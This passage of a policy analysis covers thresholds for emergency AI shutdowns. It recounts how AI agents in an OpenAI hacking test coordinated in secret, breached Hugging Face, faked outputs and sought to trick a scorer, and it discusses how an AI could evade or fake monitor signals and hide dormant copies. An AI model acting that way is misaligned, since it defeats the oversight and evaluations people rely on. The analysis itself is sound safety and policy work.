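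Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from causes that set off both, such as a bad update to software they share. Such a cause arises in 1 of every 1,000 weeks. Each sensor's other false alarms occur in 9 of every 1,000 weeks and coincide by chance in only 81 of every million. Together, the sensors therefore give a joint false alarm in about 1 of every 900 weeks, or once every 18 years. Nearly all of these joint false alarms have a shared cause, so fixing the faults peculiar to one sensor would hardly reduce their number.

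Requiring agreement also means missing more real threats. If each sensor catches 90 percent of them and the misses are independent, both sensors catch only 81 percent, so the share missed rises from 10 to 19 percent. Acting when either one sounds would cut the misses to 1 percent but produce a false alarm about once a year. A compromise is to add a third sensor and act when any two agree, which misses under 3 percent of threats and gives a false alarm about once in 3,400 weeks. False alarms would rise to about once in 800 weeks if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from causes that set off all three.

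In the worked example for the action threshold, a warning needed a likelihood ratio of about 200 to justify a national shutdown. An alarm from one of these sensors has a ratio of only 90, because the sensor sounds in 90 percent of weeks with a threat and 1 percent of weeks without one. The table shows the ratio when both sensors sound.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Joint false alarms | Likelihood ratio |
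|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 weeks | 8,100 |
| A tenth | About 1 in 900 weeks | 750 |
| Four-tenths | About 1 in 250 weeks | 200 |
| Half | About 1 in 200 weeks | 160 |

Two sensors that share half their false alarms would therefore not provide enough evidence to justify the shutdown, even though each is as accurate as before. Joint false alarms are too rare for engineers to measure the shared fraction by counting them, so they have to look directly for common causes, including shared software, power supplies, logs and staff.

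### Signals that an AI is out of control

A signal is strong evidence of loss of control if other causes rarely produce it. The table ranks six signals from weakest to strongest. The order is a judgment, because nobody has measured how often each signal appears with and without a loss of control.

| Signal | Causes other than loss of control | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, such as a model deceiving its testers | Instructions that invite the behaviour, or a model treating the test as fiction | The same behaviour in ordinary use |
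| Unexplained computing use | Forgotten jobs, billing errors, thieves mining cryptocurrency | A power meter that disagrees with the computer's own records |
| An alert from a monitor | Maintenance, authorised hacking tests, a badly tuned detector | An alert from a system that other people run |
| Physical harm | Equipment failure, human error, an attack by people | Traces of the same AI at unrelated sites |
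| Unauthorized access or copying | Human intruders, wrong permissions, automatic backups | Proof that an AI did it without instructions |
| Resistance to shutdown in operation | Software that restarts crashed programs, an operator without the right permissions | Activity that returns after engineers disable the restart software |

Test results rank lowest because they show what a model might do, and an emergency official needs to know what is happening now. They are more useful for estimating the base rate of such emergencies. Physical harm ranks lower than its seriousness might suggest. Deaths from a failed water system prove that there is an emergency, but they are weak evidence of who or what caused it. An AI that has already killed people may also have spread too far for a shutdown to work.

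Resistance to shutdown comes last because operators can test it. They can try an ordinary remedy, rule out innocent explanations for its failure and try again. The Institute for Security and Technology's 0-to-5 scale of warning levels follows a similar order. Behaviour seen only in research is level 1, and level 5 requires that corrective measures no longer work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by how long they persist as well as how severe they are. But waiting for remedies to fail gives the AI more time with each failed attempt.

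Ten alerts with one cause should count as one alert. The setting matters too, since an alert about hacking is weaker evidence of a real attack when a company is running hacking tests on the network.

### Signals of an engineered pathogen

An order to shelter would depend on different signals. A rise in sales of fever medicine is weak evidence, because seasonal influenza or a frightening news story can cause it. Genetic traces of an unknown germ in sewage are more specific, though they could come from a contaminated sample or a harmless relative of a dangerous species. A cluster of severe illness might come from a known disease, a shared chemical exposure, or doctors looking harder than usual. The evidence would be much stronger if two laboratories using different methods found the same new germ in patients who had never met. Officials wouldn't need to establish who made the germ, or whether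 anyone did, because an equally deadly and contagious natural germ would justify the same order.

In 2006, Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire thought it had an outbreak of whooping cough. A quick genetic test was positive for 142 people, and the hospital kept nearly 1,000 workers at home until their results arrived. When laboratories tried to grow the bacterium from patients' samples, they confirmed no cases. All 142 positive results depended on one test, so they were weaker evidence than they looked. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance, among other capabilities, for the US government. New surveillance systems would do most to prevent this kind of false alarm if they used different methods from the old ones.

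### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment it had designed to keep them off the Internet. Both companies have published dated accounts, from which readers can work out what each company, and an outside official, could have known at the time.

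The first signs came weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the Internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents exchanging messages through an internal server during a hacking test, and the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server. Engineers took it offline and made repairs, but the leaders handling the response did not realise what the message board meant. Testing resumed on 7 July.

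The decision on 27 June probably looked more reasonable then than it does now, because people who run a hacking test expect to see hacking. The messages were the better clue, because OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart and the test itself gave them no innocent reason to be working together. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. According to Dubach's summary of the company's later report, the first recorded action dates from 9 July, the agents entered the production systems on 11 July, and the company cut their access on 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, that it didn't know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement. It suggested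 that the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without safeguards. The attack actually came from a leading AI company's own test, a possibility Hugging Face didn't mention.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert revealed that agents were misusing OpenAI's internal systems, but nothing yet connected this to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, investigators made the connection on 20 July. They found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and said that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

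| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew | What an outside official could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI knew that agents in a test were exchanging messages | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal server | Nothing |
| 13 July | Hugging Face knew of an intruder and cut its access | Nothing, unless Hugging Face had already told law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack | The same, but not whose agents they were |
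| 19 July | OpenAI knew that agents were misusing its systems | Nothing new |
| 20 July | Both knew that they were probably investigating one attack | Nothing new, unless a company called |
| 21 July | Both knew that OpenAI's models were responsible | The same |
| 26 August | Investigators had worked out the agents' numbers and main motive | The same |

The match on 20 July was strong evidence because the two companies had collected their records separately. It also involved some luck, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came from agents attacking the company's own network, and that attack was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role. Even on 21 July the public evidence was confusing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies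 say* pointed out that the two companies described materially different routes into the system. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

Agents were still working their way into OpenAI's network on 16 July, but an official who read the disclosure that day would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that a person had used AI agents for an attack and that the attack was over. A national compute shutdown that day might have stopped the agents, but it would have been far out of proportion. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Ordinary measures therefore restored control, and the incident doesn't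 meet the stricter definition of loss of control.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had improved its monitors with hindsight, so this is weaker evidence than a catch made in advance. It also concerns only missed alarms, and how strongly an alert counts as evidence depends on the rate of false alarms too. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule is sensible when a mistaken pause interrupts one experiment, but it would be dangerous for a power grid.

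### What the outside investigators established

On 26 August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the first detailed outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

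The investigators also revised the account of the motive. In July OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. It took a week from the end of the attack to identify the responsible company, and more than six weeks to produce this account of the motive. An official deciding whether the agents would attack anyone else would have wanted to know the motive much sooner.

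The findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own response and most events before 7 July and after 13 July. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR writes that the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise, but admits that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced some of its editing. The numbers of agents and messages come fairly directly from records, so they are probably more reliable than the account of the motive, which depends on interpreting what the agents wrote.

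### When nobody knows who the attacker is

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, which RAND published in October 2025, suggests how much could depend on a government's guess about who is behind an attack. It covers four runs of an exercise in which participants played the Principals Committee, the president's senior national security advisers. On 16 July in the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread worldwide.

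In the first part, participants preferred different responses depending on the attacker, and these were incompatible because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If the attacker was China, they considered the attack an act of war and favoured moving first to block Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a terrorist group, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks.

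The participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The report calls these "no-regret" options. Misidentifying the culprit would not make them a mistake, but customers of an isolated data centre would still lose service if it turned out to be clean. Isolation therefore needs an action threshold too, though a lower one than a national shutdown does.

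Smith and colleagues also report that uncertainty about further attacks made participants favour more aggressive and disruptive action. Poor evidence could therefore lead to a stronger response, even though it makes false alarms more likely, which is usually a reason for a weaker one. But only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The findings come from observers' notes on two-hour discussions, so they are better evidence of what officials would ask than of what they would decide.

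In the story, attribution takes a week. In the real case in July 2026, it took about as long, but only because the responsible company investigated itself and came forward. A hostile government would have had strong reasons to stay silent.

### No agreed threshold

Even a correct attribution doesn't settle whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response and no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection depended mostly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders.

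*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) shows that the gap remained a year later. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who faced a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals. Without agreed triggers, participants spent time debating whether they had a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of its own model. The report came out ten days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and in that case too governments depended on what the companies chose to tell them. Several bills in Congress now contain triggers.

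The Institute for Security and Technology's levels could serve as a starting point, but the July incident is hard to classify under them. The agents were in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1. They also harmed another company and arguably showed three of the scale's seven warning signs at once, which suggests level 4. A government that had tied its emergency plan to level 4 would have spent the first day arguing over which level applied.

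For the widest shutdowns, a better threshold might require both matching evidence from two organisations that keep separate records and a failed attempt to stop the AI by ordinary means. The July incident met the first condition on 20 July but never met the second, so this rule would have correctly ruled out a national shutdown. The rule would work less well against an AI that spread within hours, because officials might lose the chance to contain it while still looking for evidence from a second organisation.

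### Signals that an adversary can hide or fake

A capable AI might try to fool its monitors by avoiding actions that set off alarms, altering the records that people check, or behaving well whenever it thinks someone is watching. The July agents made some early attempts. METR found faked command outputs, all small in scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Axios reports that the agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. An intruder with such access might be able to silence several alarms at once, a shared failure that testing each sensor individually would not reveal.

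A sensor's silence is much less reassuring if an AI can hide from it. When a sensor that catches 90 percent of real threats stays silent, the odds of a threat fall about tenfold. If the AI learns to avoid half of those detections, the sensor catches only 45 percent, and its silence cuts the odds by less than half. If the AI can always avoid the sensor, its silence is not evidence of safety. An alarm keeps more of its value because hiding doesn't add false alarms, so its likelihood ratio falls only by half, from 90 to 45.

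Faking has the opposite effect. A hostile government might fake an alarm to make a rival switch off its own computers, and an AI might fake one to draw attention away from what it was doing. If fakes raise the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 weeks to 5 in 100, the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 90 to 18, while silence is almost as informative as before. Requiring two sensors to agree gives less protection than usual, because someone faking an alarm would target both. If such fakes succeed in 1 in 1,000 weeks, the pair's false-alarm rate can't be lower than that, however reliable the sensors are.

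One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know yet whether it will be. If later systems become better at hiding, a year without detected incidents could mean either that the safeguards are working or that the monitors no longer detect incidents.

Operators can keep some of the value of silence by staging realistic attacks at unannounced times. They can also require each monitor to report at fixed intervals over a line that the AI can't reach, so that they notice when one goes quiet. A missed report can have innocent causes, such as a broken cable, so someone should inspect the machine before anybody considers a shutdown.

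## Waiting, acting in stages and standing down

When the probability of a threat passes the action threshold, acting would do less expected harm than never acting. But acting an hour later, with better evidence, might do even less. Stanislav Petrov had time to wait for radar in 1983, but an AI could spread too far to contain while engineers were still checking.

### Testing until the evidence is clear

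A tester who fixes the number of observations in advance often collects more evidence than the case needs. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a way to avoid this. After each observation, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far. If the ratio is above an upper limit, the tester concludes that the threat is real, and if it is below a lower limit, that there is no threat. Otherwise, the tester makes another observation. The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept, and are about 99 and 1/99 if the rates of false alarms and missed alarms are each 1 percent.

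Suppose a monitor gives a suspicious reading 75 percent of the time if an AI is out of control and 25 percent of the time if it isn't. Each suspicious reading multiplies the odds that the AI is out of control by three, and each reassuring one divides them by three. The tester can stop once there are five more readings of one kind than the other, which takes about 10 readings on average. A test with a fixed number of readings would need about 25 to be as accurate. More generally, when both error rates are 3 percent or less, sequential tests like this one need roughly half as many readings on average as fixed-length tests, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*. Most of the saving comes from clear cases, and an ambiguous case can take much longer than average.

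Wald's test has no deadline. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added one that the tester can't predict exactly. They proved that for many kinds of deadline the two limits should move closer together over time and eventually meet, at which point the tester should decide using whatever evidence there is. In a shutdown decision, the deadline is the moment when the AI has spread too far for the shutdown to work. Missing it does harm only if the alarm is real, so as time runs out, officials have a reason to act on weaker evidence but not to dismiss an alarm sooner.

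### What an hour's delay is worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open its option value. It usually favours delay, because a company that hasn't yet built a factory can still decide not to. But waiting can also have irreversible consequences, a problem that *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* examines for pollution. Money spent complying with a new rule can't be recovered, which is a reason to introduce it later, but the environmental damage is also permanent, which is a reason to introduce it sooner. A shutdown decision involves the same trade-off, since the deaths from a needless shutdown are permanent, but officials may never regain control of an AI that escapes while they wait.

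Suppose a warning has raised the probability of a real threat to 1 percent. As in the earlier example, a national shutdown would kill 10,000 people and save 50 million if the threat were real. The probability is 50 times the action threshold of 0.02 percent. However, engineers could spend an hour on a check that clears 90 percent of false alarms and never clears a real threat.

The alarm has a 99 percent chance of being false, and the check would clear a false alarm nine times out of ten. Waiting therefore has an 89.1 percent chance of avoiding a needless shutdown, which saves 8,910 lives on average. But if the threat is real and officials lose the ability to act during that hour, they lose the chance to save 50 million people. Since the threat has a 1 percent chance of being real, the expected loss from waiting is about 500,000 lives multiplied by the chance of losing the ability to act.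 The loss equals the saving when that chance is about 1.8 percent. Officials should wait if the chance is lower and order the shutdown at once if it is higher, even though the alarm is probably false.

In general, with q for the chance of losing the ability to act and s for the share of false alarms that the check clears, waiting is better when

q < s × (1 − p) / p × C / (e × L − C).

The table shows how the answer changes with p. The last column gives the speed of threat at which waiting breaks even, assuming the chance of losing the ability to act is the same every hour.

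| Probability that the threat is real | Highest acceptable chance of losing the ability to act in the hour | Average time until officials lose it, at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (the action threshold) | 90% | 26 minutes |
| 0.1% | 18% | 5 hours |
| 1% | 1.8% | 56 hours |
| 10% | 0.16% | 26 days |
| 50% | 0.018% | 230 days |

At a probability of 1 percent, officials should check before acting when the AI would take two weeks on average to spread beyond reach, but not when it would take a day. Delay can do as much harm when the threat escapes gradually. If a shutdown an hour later would still work but would save 1.8 percent fewer people, or about 890,000, the average loss of life from waiting would be the same as with a sudden escape.

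These results depend heavily on the assumption that the check never clears a real threat. If it cleared 1.8 percent of real threats, a reassuring result would lower the probability of a threat only to 0.02 percent, the threshold for action. Officials would gain nothing by waiting, even if the AI did nothing in the meantime. An AI that can falsify logs might well fool the check more than 1.8 percent of the time, so the check has to use evidence that the AI can't alter.

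If the check doesn't clear the alarm, the probability that the threat is real rises to about 9 percent. The highest acceptable risk of the AI getting beyond reach during another hour-long check of the same quality then falls tenfold, to about 0.18 percent. If that risk is 1 percent an hour, officials should therefore wait for one check but not for two.

Nobody has measured how fast an AI could get beyond reach, so officials would have to average their guesses. If they think the chance of it getting beyond reach in any given hour is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the average is about 5 percent, which favours acting at once. The higher guess accounts for nearly all of that average, even though the lower one is just as likely.

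Some of the useful time may also be gone before officials hear anything. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation to an imaginary AI company based on public documents. It finds that delays in monitoring and intervention could make otherwise sound measures ineffective, and questions whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for agents that act so quickly. If an AI needs two hours to spread, a half-hour delay followed by an hour's check leaves 30 minutes to get an order approved and carried out.

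### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Officials have options between waiting and the most drastic action. In his May 2026 framework, Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. He also distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which results from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them. For example, many AI agents might accidentally set off a chain of reactions too fast for anyone to supervise.

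| Class | Extent of the disruption | Adversarial cases | Accidental cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the threat | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
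| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

For accidental cases, he recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt a system automatically and reset quickly, as stock-market halts do. Breaking the connections between the systems should stop the problem, and engineers can then investigate and restore service. If a circuit breaker fails, the systems should disconnect by default.

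An adversarial AI would adapt to an interruption and might still be there when service returned. Gruetzemacher recommends an escalation ladder for these cases, in which each step needs approval from a higher level of government and stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, where steps were partly signals to the other side. He uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate and to control who can authorize it.

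Officials may not know at first which kind they are facing. Gruetzemacher admits that the framework doesn't explain how to tell them apart. Some accidental cases could look like deliberate attacks. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated in secret and attacked another company, but they were mostly trying to pass a test. In an unclear case, it seems safest to start with a quick interruption and not to reset it until the cause is known.

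He also suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when an incident's damage is about as great as the damage the measures would do. If he means damage already done, this test would delay action for too long, because a shutdown can't reverse past harm. The relevant comparison is between the damage a shutdown would do and the harm it could still prevent.

### Very high confidence or a default to shutdown

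Gruetzemacher wants both extremely high confidence that the threat is real and approval at the highest political level before a Class 2 shutdown. He accepts that this confidence may not come quickly, and says a procedure may be needed to shut down critical infrastructure by default if nobody can reach the people in charge of it.

The action-threshold formula doesn't always support such a high standard. Suppose a worldwide power shutdown would kill 100 million people and save 4 billion if the threat were real. The threshold would be 2.5 percent. It would rise to about 91 percent only if the shutdown saved no more than 110 million. A better argument for the high standard is that nobody can estimate these numbers well and a mistake would be catastrophic. But officials who follow that standard will sometimes act too late.

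If the default were to shut down power when contact is lost, very weak evidence could trigger a measure that otherwise requires very strong evidence. A cyberattack, a solar storm or an ordinary equipment failure can cut off communications. The government's own response could also cut them off, since cutting networks is a Class 1 measure. Officials who cut the Internet to avoid a power shutdown might cause one by losing contact with grid operators. A hostile government could also cause one by cutting the right lines.

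Acting by default when contact is lost makes more sense for less destructive measures. If a data centre loses contact with its supervisors, disconnecting its AI systems would do limited harm. For a power shutdown, loss of contact should at most supplement direct evidence of an attack. An AI could then prevent a shutdown by isolating the people able to order it, but that risk seems preferable to letting a broken cable turn off a country's electricity.

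### The case against acting in stages

Escalating in steps could give an adversary time to prepare. If officials start by isolating one suspicious system, copies of the AI elsewhere may notice and begin hiding or spreading. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has begun operating independently but hasn't yet set up backup copies, so it still depends on computers that people can identify. A shutdown would do the most good in this period, but the period could end while officials are still trying milder measures.

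Suppose officials take three preliminary steps of an hour each, none of which hinders the AI, and the AI has a 5 percent chance of getting beyond reach each hour. They would have a 14 percent chance of being too late. In the worked example, where the threat has a 1 percent chance of being real, the delay would cause about 71,000 deaths on average, seven times as many as the shutdown itself would cause.

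There may also be few useful intermediate steps. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many, because the AI agents would be coordinating or would have copied themselves widely. Officials who planned to act on one building, then two or three, might have to go straight from one to a whole region.

However, a well-chosen early step can reduce the risk of waiting. Suppose again that the AI has a 5 percent chance each hour of getting beyond reach. Suppose also that disconnecting the suspected data centres from outside networks would lower that chance to 1 percent but kill 1,000 people. Disconnecting them and spending an hour on the check would save about 2,900 more lives on average than ordering the full shutdown at once. Without the disconnection, waiting for the check would be worse than the immediate shutdown.

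The full shutdown would be better if the disconnection alerted copies elsewhere and so left the hourly risk at 5 percent or raised it. An early step should therefore remove something the AI needs, such as its network connections, and not just show that people are suspicious. Extra monitoring from equipment the AI can't see is also fairly safe. Questioning the AI or restricting only some of its known copies is riskier.

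Officials can also prepare the next step while the current one is in force, for instance by warning hospitals and staying on the phone with the people who must approve a shutdown. They should be able to skip steps if new evidence shows that the threat is spreading fast. With both provisions, staging looks better than an immediate national shutdown for most weak warnings, especially in accidental cases, which involve no adversary to alert. Staging looks worst for a capable AI detected just after it has escaped, when the most complete action that is ready to use may be best.

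### When to stand down

Gruetzemacher puts a separate stage, threat neutralization, between containment and the return of service, because a contained AI may survive. In an accidental case, neutralization could be as simple as switching off the channel the agents used to coordinate. An adversarial AI could have hidden dormant copies, and any copy still running might try to deceive or persuade the people looking for it.

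Standing down after a false alarm requires different evidence. Failing to find an AI doesn't prove there never was one, because it could be hidden. An innocent explanation that accounts for every warning sign is much stronger evidence. If that explanation were as complete as the one for the June 1980 false alarm, which was traced to a faulty chip, officials could restore service without first inspecting every computer in the country.

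When the threat is real, officials need a separate threshold for restoring service. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each extra day of shutdown kills 5,000 people, and that restoring service with a surviving copy still hidden would lead to 50 million deaths. If there is a surviving copy, each day of inspection has a 50 percent chance of finding it. Another day of inspection then saves more lives than it takes, on average, as long as the probability of a surviving copy is above 0.02 percent. If officials start with a probability of 10 percent, they should restore service only after ten days of inspections that find nothing.

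As with sensors, the ten inspections would count separately only if they could fail for different reasons.

The pressure to restore service early is partly justified, because each day of shutdown does more harm than the one before. If a day of shutdown came to kill 50,000 people, the threshold would rise to 0.2 percent and six days of clean inspections would be enough. But the pressure can also lead people to restore service too soon, because they can see the damage from the shutdown but not a dormant copy. Companies losing money would have a reason to declare the threat over, while the officials who ordered the shutdown might prolong it to avoid admitting they were wrong.

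The people who verify that the threat is gone should therefore be independent of both groups. They would need tools that the AI couldn't have altered and access to the affected machines. Officials should agree with them beforehand on what result would end the shutdown, since agreeing will be harder once people are dying from it.

### The order of reconnection

Turning everything back on at once would give a surviving copy both computers and communications. If officials have cut the power but not the networks, Gruetzemacher suggests disabling the networks before restoring power, so that computers start in isolation. He recommends keeping them in a safe mode, used only for diagnosis, until inspectors have verified that the threat is gone.

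A cautious order for restoring services would begin with electricity, which keeps people alive. The engineers restarting the grid would need telephone and data lines separate from the networks that remain off. Hospitals, water companies and food distributors would come next. They would use software copied before the incident and be connected in small groups, with no links between the groups. Other businesses could follow once those groups had run normally for some time. Data centres that could run a powerful AI would come last.

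Home computers and phones are a harder problem, because nobody can inspect them all. At first, they could be allowed to connect only to a short list of approved services, which would make it harder for pieces of an AI on different devices to reassemble. But a dormant copy might wait until all the restrictions had ended, so a quiet trial period would be only weak evidence that the AI was gone. Inspectors could look for dormant copies by showing an isolated group of devices false news that everything was back to normal and watching for unexpected activity. Gruetzemacher says that replacing the networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence, but he thinks a government is unlikely to do this unless the incident had come close to threatening human survival.

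### How OpenAI ended its pause

OpenAI went through a much smaller stand-down in autumn 2026. It had paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited Internet access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which gave outsiders no measurable condition to check.

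During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live Internet. OpenAI said the agents found no route they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

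The models came back without Internet access, which made the restart gradual in one important respect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a wider version of this approach, in which models move from closed research environments to use by employees and then to release to outside customers, with a safety review before each move.

OpenAI also proposed a stricter condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart. It argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing a frontier training run, ideally in a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restart, where it belongs after a real loss of control. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them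 as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The weakest part was independent verification. OpenAI set the condition for restarting, ran the tests and judged the results. It announced the restart three weeks afterwards. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that neither group had verified the fixes.

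## Who can order a shutdown or mass sheltering today

OpenAI could pause and restart its training without anybody's permission because it owned the models, but a government would need legal authority to stop the training. No US statute clearly lets an official order AI data centres to shut down, though the sponsors of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act want to create that power. Congress wrote the closest existing powers for blackouts, wars and dealings with foreigners, and an AI out of control might not meet their conditions.

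### Electricity

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, comes closest to a power to shut down the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order the owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure to do whatever he thinks necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. He doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing. Under the Energy Department's rules, the emergency begins as soon as the president gives the secretary the declaration.

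The U.S. Code defines such an emergency narrowly, however. The definition covers physical attacks, malicious electronic acts, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, and only when they significantly harm the grid's reliability or are about to. An AI hacking power stations would probably qualify, and the secretary might then be able to have utilities disconnect the data centres it was using. An AI that copied itself between data centres without harming the grid would not qualify.

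Section 202(c) of the same act is easier to use, because the energy secretary can act without the president. The secretary can use it during a war, or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes". But it authorises him to require temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. It is a power to keep electricity flowing, so using it to cut off a customer would be hard to justify. The orders for one emergency were in effect from June 2017 to March 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

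On 18 May 2026, during unusually hot weather, the energy secretary used section 202(c) to let PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, tell data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators. Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026) explains that PJM could do this only as a last resort, when rolling blackouts were close or already happening, and only for three days. The department had issued similar orders in January. These orders free up electricity for other customers while the data centres' computers keep running. To stop an AI, an official would also have to forbid the use of the generators.

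Grid operators can cut off customers without asking a minister. In the Texas blackout of February 2021, control-room staff ordered the first cuts shortly after 1 a.m. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires large new data centres to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely during a power shortage. The same equipment would also cut power to an AI running in one of those data centres, but the operators' authority to use it comes from their duty to keep the grid stable.

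### Communications and foreign transactions

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming any national emergency. Closing wire facilities, which would include the cables that carry most Internet traffic, requires a war or a threat of war. An AI attack that officials blamed on a foreign government might meet that requirement, but an escaped American AI doing the same damage probably wouldn't. Franklin Roosevelt used section 706 in the Second World War, but no president has used it to cut the Internet.

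The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after he declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Presidents invoke it often, most recently on 26 August 2026 over foreign equipment in the electricity grid, according to King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System* (2026). The act would be useful against an AI that a foreign company was running on rented American computers, but it fits poorly if the company, the computers and the AI are all American.

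The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its main powers to compel companies are mostly powers to make them produce things. The legal website Lawfare points out that Congress designed these powers with steel mills and tank factories in mind, and that they are awkward to apply to disputes about AI safeguards.

### Sheltering

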